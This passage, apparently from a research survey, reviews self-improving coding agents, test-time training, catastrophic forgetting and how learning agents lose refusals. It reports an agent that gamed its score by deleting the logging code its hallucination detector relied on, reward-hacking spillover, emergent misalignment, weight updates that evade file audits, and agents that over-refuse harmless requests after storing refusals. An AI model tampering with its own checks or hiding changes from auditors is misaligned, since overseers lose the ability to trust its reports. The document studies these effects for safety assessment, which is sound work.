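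Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of each task, so nothing carries over to the next and its capabilities do not drift, although the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as evolving continuously. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the tools as a next step, which would make drift possible.

Small test sets make several of the gains look larger than they are. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in its search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Live-SWE-agent's advantage with Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 14 points on a random 50 tasks and 4.8 points on all 500. The Self-Improving Coding Agent scored 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, so the highest of 16 scores is probably partly due to luck.

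The gains are not just luck, though. Three separate Darwin runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The Mendel agent solved 210 of the full 225 Polyglot tasks (93.3%), although its search had used only about a quarter of them. Its result on SWE-bench Verified is less certain. The paper's main text reports an improvement from 68.3% to 78.3%, but an appendix lists the final score in the same setting as 61.7%, which would be a decline.

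### What the agents discovered

The improvements are mostly ordinary software engineering. The Darwin agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a specific string instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model review the candidates and choose one. The Self-Improving Coding Agent wrote similar editing tools, and in round 9 it added a tool that finds where Python code defines a name. One line of Mendel agents learned to read a project's tests before writing anything and to treat them as a strict specification, down to the exact error messages.

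Some of these changes improve scores by using more computing. Several attempts and a review cost more than one attempt, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm that their better agents were more expensive to run. But extra computing can't explain all of the improvement. After 15 rounds, the Self-Improving Coding Agent solved 51% of the SWE-bench tasks, its average cost per problem across its benchmarks had fallen from $1.91 to $1.70, and it was slightly faster.

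Better agents also seem to make better edits. When the original Darwin agent wrote all the modifications, the best result on SWE-bench was 39%, compared with 50% when improved agents edited themselves. On Polyglot, the figures were 28% and 38%. This is some evidence that the gains compound. However, coding skill alone does not determine how well a model can improve its scaffold. In the Mendel experiments, Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for coding, improved only from 33.3% to 41.7%. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that it was worse at diagnosing failed attempts.

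### Transfer to other models and tasks

Researchers froze the finished scaffold and replaced the model to test whether the scaffold merely suited the original model's quirks. If it did, it should help the new model little.

| Scaffold developed with | Model it was moved to | Test | First scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Darwin) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0 | 59.5 |
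| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Darwin) | o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| o3-mini, edits by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Darwin) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Mendel) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Mendel) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 75.0 |

Transfer often produces large gains, but not reliably. The gain in the third row is about one point, and moving the same scaffold to Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a similarly small gain.

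Transfer between benchmarks is also mixed. The Darwin scaffold developed on SWE-bench doubled the Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, whereas the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues moved two Polyglot scaffolds to SWE-bench Pro, where the starting agent solved 16.7% of tasks. Their own scaffold solved 26.7% and a Huxley scaffold 13.3%. The Huxley scaffold solved only two fewer of the 60 tasks than the starting agent, which is stronger evidence that it didn't help than that it did harm. All of these are coding tests, so they provide little evidence about whether a scaffold improved on code would help an agent plan laboratory work or commit fraud.

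### New capability or better elicitation

These results could mean that the system gained new abilities, or that the model could always do the work but the first scaffold failed to bring this out. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result strongly favours the second interpretation. The newer model scored 19.0% in the original scaffold, about the same as its predecessor, but 59.5% in a scaffold it had no part in writing, even though it had learned nothing in between.

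Scaffolds built by people provide a second comparison. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 mini solved 44.0% with the first Huxley scaffold, 49.0% with the evolved one, and 47.6% with SWE-agent, a public scaffold designed by people. Switching to SWE-agent would therefore have produced most of the gain, and the evolved scaffold's remaining advantage is about four tasks. The best Darwin agent likewise performed about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced.

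ELITE's results support the same conclusion. A loop that selects edits by score adds outside information to the scaffold, since the scores show which of many edits happen to work. ELITE receives no such information, yet it came within three points of the loops that do. Apparently the model could find most of the useful changes by reading its own code.

Self-improvement loops also help little when the initial scaffold is not limiting the model's performance. Robeyns and colleagues tested their loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on these, while the agent system built around it averaged 76% and hardly improved. Some of the reasoning aids the agent added may even have interrupted the model's own reasoning.

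The first interpretation still has some merit. A capability, as defined earlier, belongs to a system, and a system with better tools can complete work that the old one could not. Some of the tools are substantial. In one task, Live-SWE-agent wrote a program to decode library catalogue records stored in a binary format, which basic commands can't easily display. But the model wrote that program itself within a single task, so a patient tester could have seen it do so on the day of release. The DeepSeek results are harder to interpret because those models ran with their extended reasoning turned off, and the new scaffold may have partly replaced reasoning that a tester could have turned back on.

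For someone who assessed the first scaffold, the two interpretations imply different mistakes. Let θ be the weights of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, σ₀ the first scaffold and σ₁ the evolved one, with the task prompt and the rest of the elicitation e unchanged:

C((θ, σ₀), e) = 19.0%

C((θ, σ₁), e) = 59.5%

If the difference is new capability, the original assessment was right when made but later became outdated, so the assessor needs to retest whenever the scaffold changes. If the difference is latent ability, the assessment already underestimated what the model could be made to do on the day of release. Retesting in the old scaffold would not reveal this, because the score would still be 19%.

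For coding, the evidence mostly supports the second diagnosis. This is fairly good news for assessors, because testing with the best available scaffold at the outset would cover much of what an agent later finds by modifying itself. However, a search lasting weeks may find combinations that a testing team with a few days would miss.

### When the loop games its own score

In the clearest documented case, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the loop to produce agents that invented command results less often. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as plain text, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything.

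To measure the fault, the researchers had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imitations. If it produced none, it could earn a second point for using tools in every call to the model. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the loop ran for 150 rounds.

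One agent earned 1.67 of the 2 points through real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that recorded the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. The researchers discovered this by reading the code, since the score alone looked like complete success.

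The researchers had already hidden the detection functions from the agents during editing, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Agents could still game the detector because it depended on markers that their own code produced. An evaluator can avoid this weakness by recording tool calls outside any code the agent can change.

Leaked answers could also have inflated scores in the main Darwin experiments, because the model that diagnosed failures on SWE-bench received the benchmark's private tests and could have passed answers on to the agent. The researchers inspected the logs and edits and found no hard-coded solutions. The transfer to Polyglot also makes it unlikely that leaked answers explain much of the gain.

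The Darwin agents could not alter the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. Some other designs loosen such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable and have improved performance in several domains. Making that procedure editable gives an evaluator more code to protect or inspect.

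### From the laboratory to agents in service

These loops resemble product development more than ordinary use. They run before anyone relies on the agent, and researchers then freeze the best version and test it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use any of their agents for real development work. In their main run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. Testing a broken copy costs a laboratory roughly $60, but a failure like this in an agent already in service could cause an outage.

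In their theoretical argument for the Huxley method, Wang and colleagues assume that only the final agent's performance matters and that the test environment resets between attempts. But a deployed agent's failures matter as they happen, and it may never see the same job twice.

Feedback in service is also less accurate. Suppose an edit raises an agent's true success rate from 50% to 55%, and the loop compares the old and new versions on 50 separate tasks each. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the better version would score lower roughly 31% of the time. Now suppose that users also misreport one outcome in five, in either direction. The expected difference shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the loop would rank the versions wrongly about 38% of the time. It would need nearly three times as many tasks to be as reliable as before. (These figures are invented, and real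 users' mistakes may well be less evenly balanced.)

A deployed agent may also have only its current version to build on. The Darwin experiment included a variant without an archive, which always edited its latest working version and reached only 23% on SWE-bench. ELITE builds each version from the previous one too, but it did much better, perhaps because it compares several candidate changes before adopting one.

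ELITE is the most relevant of these systems to deployed agents because it shows that an agent can improve without a benchmark score to guide it. Its checks on candidate changes establish only that the new version runs, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed them. The researchers learned that the agent had improved because they tested it on a benchmark after it had edited itself. An operator who let an agent edit itself this way would have no such measurement unless someone arranged one, and so might not notice if the agent got worse.

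A good score also would not settle whether a change is safe to keep. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that success on a task is evidence that an update is useful, but does not authorise the agent to reuse it more widely. For example, a tool that skips a confirmation step may work on a test server and later delete a customer's data. The benchmarks in these experiments would reward the tool for saving time and, because they involve no customers, would not count this harm against it.

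## Experiments on training during use

The agents described so far learned without any change to their models' weights. In other experiments, researchers continued to train the model while it worked, and in several of these, scores rose by 20 points or more. Many of these gains disappear when researchers reset the model for the next problem, so they can't accumulate as drift. Updates that persist can accumulate, but they often damage the model's existing abilities, sometimes in areas the training didn't target.

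### What a weight update does

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For each weight, the training software calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

As before, θ stands for the weights. L is the loss, and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the slope of the loss for each weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the desired output is an example text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

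Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights. It leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to the large one. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin ones have rank 16, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator who keeps this addition (the adapter) in a separate file can undo the whole update by removing it, but can't remove one bad lesson this way and keep the rest.

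### Training on one problem, then resetting

Test-time training treats each input as its own learning task, adapting a model to that input and using the adapted version only there. The usual practice, as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes it, is instead to train one model to do well on average and then apply it to every input. Statisticians were already fitting separate models around individual data points in the 1970s.

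For language models, much of the early work used ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model on altered copies of each puzzle's examples, such as rotated or reflected grids. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that, on ARC's private puzzles, voting over answers to altered copies raised accuracy 2.6-fold and fine-tuning on the puzzle raised it a further threefold.

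Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested a model with one billion weights on eight ARC puzzles. The model solved none from the examples alone. It solved all eight when trained with settings that people had worked out earlier, but the researchers had picked puzzles that such settings could solve. When the model chose its own settings, 20% of attempts succeeded, rising to 72.5% (29 of 40) after reinforcement learning on how to choose them.

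*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applied the idea to research problems. In its method, TTT-Discover, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 candidate solutions, a program scores them, and the software updates the model's weights. A run repeats this 50 times and costs about $500. Because only the best solution is kept, the update favors the best attempts over the average. It counts each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward and a larger β gives the best attempts more influence. With β = 2 and four attempts scoring 1, 1, 1 and 2, the best one gets a 71% share.

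In a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, the full TTT-Discover method produced a program that ran in 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The best program from the same search without training took 2,061, and the best of 25,600 independent attempts took 5,352. Training made less difference on a task of removing noise from genetic data, where a frozen model with an evolutionary search scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets and TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73. A successor, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that proposes high-level changes, which avoids adapting the much larger model that writes the solutions.

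After a reset, the hundredth problem starts from the same weights as the first, so these gains are a form of elicitation, C(z₀, e′) − C(z₀, e) in the earlier notation, rather than drift. For some problems this elicitation is powerful. Testers who only examine the model without this training may underestimate what somebody with $500 and the means to train it could achieve on a problem with an automatic score. If an agent saves the fast code in its skill library, the benefit persists through storage after the weights are reset.

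### Learning from a majority vote

Most questions come without an automatic way to score answers, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The software updates the weights and goes through the same questions again, without using the correct answers.

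The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
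| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from better elicitation, since a model can score higher just by learning to stop and state its answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-weight model at first solved 25.9%, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens. This explanation fits less well for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already had extensive reasoning training and still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

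The method can work even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer for 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the model's wrong answers often differed from one another. Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight attempts give 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The vote picks 2, and the five other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so five of the eight rewards are right. But the update encourages only the wrong answer 2, so high reward accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model is being trained toward right answers.

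*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can get worse. A popular wrong answer earns rewards, so its share of the vote grows each round. To counter this, the paper verifies answers with an external tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead monitors how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, to intervene before the correct answer disappears.

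Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong, which are bad luck in sampling and a model that is wrong more often than right. If a model picks the right answer to a two-choice question 60% of the time, a vote of nine attempts is right 73% of the time, and more attempts would help. If it picks the right answer 40% of the time, the vote is right only 27% of the time, and more attempts would make it worse. In general, nobody can tell that a model is wrong more often than right without outside information. Their method makes more cautious updates where the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

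Zuo and colleagues started each benchmark from the original model, so the gains in the table did not build on one another. The gains could persist if an operator kept the trained weights, because training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others. Persistent updates could also combine several training methods. *Learning on the Job* (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B on existing tasks chosen for their relevance to the target, then applied the majority-vote method. This gave better results on mathematics than either method alone.

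### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues designed their method, SEAL, to give a model lasting knowledge. A model with seven billion parameters reads a passage, lists its implications and trains on that list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

The model also learns to write more useful lists. It writes five lists for each of 50 passages. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list and tests the copy. The model then trains on the best list for each passage, meaning the one that produced the best copy. The researchers ran two such rounds. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

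| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the original model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so the form of the material clearly matters. The prompt mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. The original model reached 49.4% without reinforcement learning when it was asked to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications.

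In the first column, each passage starts from the same weights, so the results don't show the effect of accumulated updates. In a separate test, Zweiger and colleagues kept the updates from eight passages in succession, and performance on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL needs questions with known answers while it learns to write its lists, and one round of this training took about six hours on two H100 chips.

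A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit broadly enough to include changes to a scaffold as well as to weights, but both studies let the model choose only training data and training settings.

### Learning continuously from a stream

The system in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design of a product. It sits behind an ordinary chat interface. One chip answers requests while another trains an adapter on recent conversations and passes it to the live model. In each of 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, and a verifier scored its compliance.

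The original model complied 27.2% of the time, and 24.1% with earlier examples added to its context. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods reached 43.9% and 49.0%. The best method, SDPO, which turns text feedback into a training signal, reached 75.2%. These final scores include scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached in the stream, SDPO averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for examples in context. Resisting manipulation is arguably closer to a propensity than a capability, so these results are better evidence of how quickly behaviour can change than of new abilities.

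The system stores conversations and reuses them for several updates, which helps it learn from little data. With one of the standard methods, keeping conversations for up to 25 updates improved performance, but keeping them for 50 destabilised training. By then, the stored conversations came from a model too different from the current one.

Another line of research builds learning into the network's design. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, the network's running memory is a small model that trains as the network processes text. *Nested Learning* (2025) develops the idea in a model called Hope, whose memory components update at different rates so that some change quickly while others preserve older material. The paper also examines how to adapt an existing model to learn continually. Several of its tests measure how well a model uses information in long texts, which is closer to learning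 within one session than to learning over months of deployment.

In-place TTT (2026) also updates weights as it reads, but it resets them between inputs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B and found no steady improvement from In-place TTT over successive stages of training.

### How researchers measure forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Researchers measure it by testing the model on every task after each stage of training. The scores below are invented examples for a model trained in three stages.

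| | Tool use | Finance | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After training on tool use | 60 | 32 | 48 |
| After training on finance | 52 | 70 | 45 |
| After training on biology | 50 | 58 | 65 |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses a measure called backward transfer, which compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model learned it:

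BWT = [(50 − 60) + (58 − 70)] / 2 = −11

Fallah and colleagues measure loss as the drop from the best score since the model learned the task to the final score, which here is also 11 points. In their experiment, the loss was 8.9 points with examples in context and 4.2 with SDPO.

Comparison with the first row is more relevant to a safety assessor. The model in the table has forgotten some of what it learned about tool use and finance, but it is still better at both than it was at release. Neither formula measures abilities outside the training sequence, so a decline in those abilities since release may go unnoticed.

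O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for both kinds of loss. They trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time, then tested it on the first 19. When they trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, the model answered only 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly, but its average on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned, so ordinary updates may do less damage.

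Knowledge or abilities that disappear from test results may also still be in the weights. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet the log-probability it assigned to a plain statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of its original increase. Most of the wrong answers contained content from later facts. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten material could be recovered.

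### Why gains and losses occur together

A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. If an update on task A has gradient g_A, its effect on the loss for task B is roughly

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The product in brackets is positive when similar changes to the weights would help both tasks, in which case B improves too, and negative when the tasks need opposite changes. For example, if a model has two weights, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01, the update lowers the loss on A by about 0.10 and raises the loss on B by about 0.05, so the average loss falls even though the model has become worse at B.

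In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught models six sets of material in sequence. The models retained most of it, but over the full sequence their scores fell by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other tests. The average loss across the four tests was only about 6 points. More than half of the HellaSwag loss had occurred by the end of the first set.

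An average can also combine results from different models. In the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B above, the average score rises by 23.8 points despite a 1.4-point fall on GPQA. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark, so the GPQA result shows that the method failed to help on those questions, but not whether training on mathematics made the model worse at science.

### What reduces forgetting

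Rehearsal, which mixes earlier material into each new round of training, has the strongest support. In one training sequence tested by Liu, Lu and colleagues, it raised retention of the first task after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. In a longer procedure, an 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8% of its original performance on every earlier task. But the model became worse at learning. In one run, its score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last, and the second run was similar.

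Varied training examples also help models retain facts. When O'Neill and colleagues taught later facts through varied examples instead of repeated statements, retention of an earlier fact rose by 37.6 points. Varying the examples for the earlier fact made no clear difference. Some of the benefit may come from smaller weight changes, because repeating one sentence changed the weights more. Still, the result suggests that testing an update when it is made can't establish how long its effects will last.

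O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep successive updates from overlapping. Accuracy was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference across three runs to show a benefit. Chan has tested whether in-context learning allows more targeted weight updates by helping a model infer which task it is facing.

A training method that works for skills may not work for facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, finance and biology in turn. SDFT, which holds each new version of the model close to the previous one, was the only one of eight methods to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But when the model was trained on changes in Wikipedia, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, handled the changed facts better.

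Liu, Lu and colleagues also made their updates reversible. The released model stores each weight rounded to one of 16 values, and their method keeps each updated weight within the range that rounds to its released value. Rounding the updated weights again therefore restores the released file exactly. The updated model still behaves differently while it is running, so an auditor who checked only the released file would miss the change. The researchers do not claim that earlier validation applies to the updated model.

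### How close these experiments are to products

| Experiment | Size of model (weights) | Length of learning | What happens to the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL on ARC | 1 billion | One puzzle | Reset |
| TTT-Discover | About 120 billion | 50 updates on one problem | No further use once a solution is found |
| TTRL | Up to 32 billion | 10 to 80 passes over a benchmark | Kept within one benchmark |
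| SEAL on successive passages | 7 billion | 8 passages | Kept |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 4 billion | 20 facts | Kept |
| CLaaS | 8 billion | 100 scenarios | Kept |
| In-Cell Learning, full procedure | Up to 8 billion | 6 tasks | Kept, but removable |

The experiments in which updates accumulate use models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models may not be safer, since Fallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting got worse with size. The sequences of updates are also short. Cursor retrains its coding model on live use as often as every five hours, so it could make 20 updates in about four days. But a commercial update probably uses far more data than a single invented fact, so the number of updates is only a rough basis for comparison.

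Laboratory feedback is also unusually good. SEAL learns from questions with known answers, and CLaaS has a verifier for every scenario. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a task with a very noisy signal, using company filings to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. GRPO lost accuracy on both past and future years.

Users' comments are ambiguous as well as noisy. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one comment may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A user who asks for a shorter answer may want all answers shorter, or only emails, or only this one.

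## Experiments on refusals and dangerous abilities in learning agents

A learning agent can become more dangerous by gaining a harmful ability or by no longer refusing to use one it already has. Experiments have repeatedly found that agents refuse less after learning, even when they learned only from harmless work. Evidence about new dangerous abilities is far scarcer, because researchers have rarely measured them more than once in the same agent.

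### Why refusals matter to a capability assessment

In the terms used so far, refusing is a propensity, not a capability. But the harm a system does depends on both:

p(harm) = p(attempt) × p(success | attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the system tries to carry out a harmful request, and p(success | attempt) is the probability that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose a system refuses 95% of requests for some kind of attack and completes 60% of those it attempts. It then completes 3% of all such requests. If its refusal rate falls to 50%, it completes 30%, although it is no more skilled than before.

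A careful capability assessment measures what the system can do when it doesn't refuse, so the result would be 60% both times. But the developer may have released the system because separate tests showed that users could rarely access the ability, and those test results are now outdated.

Many safety tests report only p(harm), usually called the "attack success rate". A rise in this rate could come from fewer refusals, more skill or both, which makes some of the results below hard to interpret.

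### Earlier findings on fine-tuning

The worry that further training can make a model less safe is older than learning agents. Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved in areas unrelated to code. Later that year, two other groups reported similar spillovers from reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that flawed examples caused dishonesty in other domains even when they made up only 1% to 5% of the training data.

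In most of this work, researchers chose the training data. A learning agent gathers its own, and most of it comes from ordinary jobs.

### Before and after learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe when they learn by updating their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call this loss of safety "misevolution". Some of their agents learned from harmless tasks, and others received material that the researchers had written or planted.

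| What changed | Experience | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Harmless tasks that the models generated themselves | Same model before training | Safety scores fell in every model |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmless: three rounds of software repairs | Same agent without memory | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Memory of a service agent | 40 histories, written by the researchers | Same models without memory | Unsafe actions rose from 0% to an average of 71.8% |
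| Tools the agent wrote | Harmless first task, then a security-sensitive one | None | 65.5% of second tasks handled unsafely |
| Tools from the internet | 371 samples with planted malicious code | None | Agents rejected at most 7.3% |
| Workflow | Harmless coding exercises | The original one-step workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The coding agent, which used Qwen3-Coder-480B, distilled strategies from its repair work. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt along with requests for malicious code, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. After learning, it did not refuse 45.6% of requests, but it completed fewer than half of those. The agent had mostly become more willing to try to write malicious code, and nothing in these results suggests that it had become better at it.

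Before workflow optimisation, the system refused 36.3% of harmful requests and carried out 54.4%, so it succeeded in 85% of the cases it didn't refuse (54.4 / 63.7). Afterwards, it refused 5.6% and carried out 83.1%, a success rate of 88% (83.1 / 94.4). If the success rate had stayed at 85%, the share of harmful requests carried out would still have risen to about 80.6%. Lost refusals therefore account for roughly 26 points of the 29-point increase, and better execution for the rest. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

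The service-agent result should be interpreted more cautiously, because Shao and colleagues wrote histories in which the action with the best past ratings was against the user's or the company's interests. In one, an agent with a record of well-received reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The 71.8% figure shows that models readily follow a misleading record, but it doesn't measure how often real work would produce one. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, which was closer to real use, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60. It became much less safe after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers tested the agent on only ten queries each time, but the result suggests that one event can change an agent's behaviour between two scheduled tests.

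The decline was gradual with weight updates. The researchers trained two seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps, tested them every 10 steps, and saw safety scores drift downwards throughout. Some of the models in this part of the study were base models, which come straight from pre-training, so they had little refusal training to lose. An agent that operates a computer gives clearer evidence, because it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training on its own failures, and did neither afterwards.

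The two tool experiments show that agents often write or accept unsafe code, but they do not measure a change in this behavior. An agent that wrote a new tool for each task might have been just as careless.

Repairs only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level.

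### Harmless experience with a control for length

The coding agent's prompt was longer after learning, so the length alone might have weakened its refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility with agents that learned only from harmless tasks, either on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. They compared each agent with its original state and with a control agent whose instructions they had lengthened by as much as the lessons would have.

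The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that agents using ReasoningBank carried out.

| Model | Web: before | Web: with lessons | Web: longer prompt | Household: before | Household: with lessons | Household: longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
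| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

On average, lessons raised the web figure by 12.2 points and a longer prompt by 1.4. In the household, lessons added 6.5 points, while the longer prompt made almost no difference. The control isn't perfectly neutral, because the padding GPT-4o wrote included extra constraints that may have made the agents a little more careful. Even so, length can't explain most of the effect.

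Agent Workflow Memory, with a frozen store, gave similar results. Harmful completions rose in all 21 comparisons across seven models and three safety tests. The average increase was 11.9 points on the web test in the table, 7.7 on the household test and 3.4 on a larger set of web tasks. Individual figures can rest on few cases, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 17 harmful tasks out of 100 before and 23 after. The agreement across models is stronger evidence, although they all faced the same tests.

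Annotators then examined cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to carry out a task, and the agent followed the steps when it should have refused. But some lessons had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish tasks that formatting errors had previously blocked. Such lessons accounted for 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and 0% to 17% of the web cases. Some of the apparent loss of caution in the household test was therefore an improvement in the agent's ability to complete tasks.

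The effect grew when agents retrieved more lessons at once, even though each lesson was harmless. In a run of more than 800 steps, the share of harmful web tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55% and did not return to its starting level.

Real users also make harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience. When the memory recorded only successful completions of these tasks, the agents became even less safe. When it included refusals, harmful completions rose much less, but the agents began refusing harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. An agent that often receives harmful requests could therefore become less useful as well as less safe.

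### Unsafe work saved as a skill

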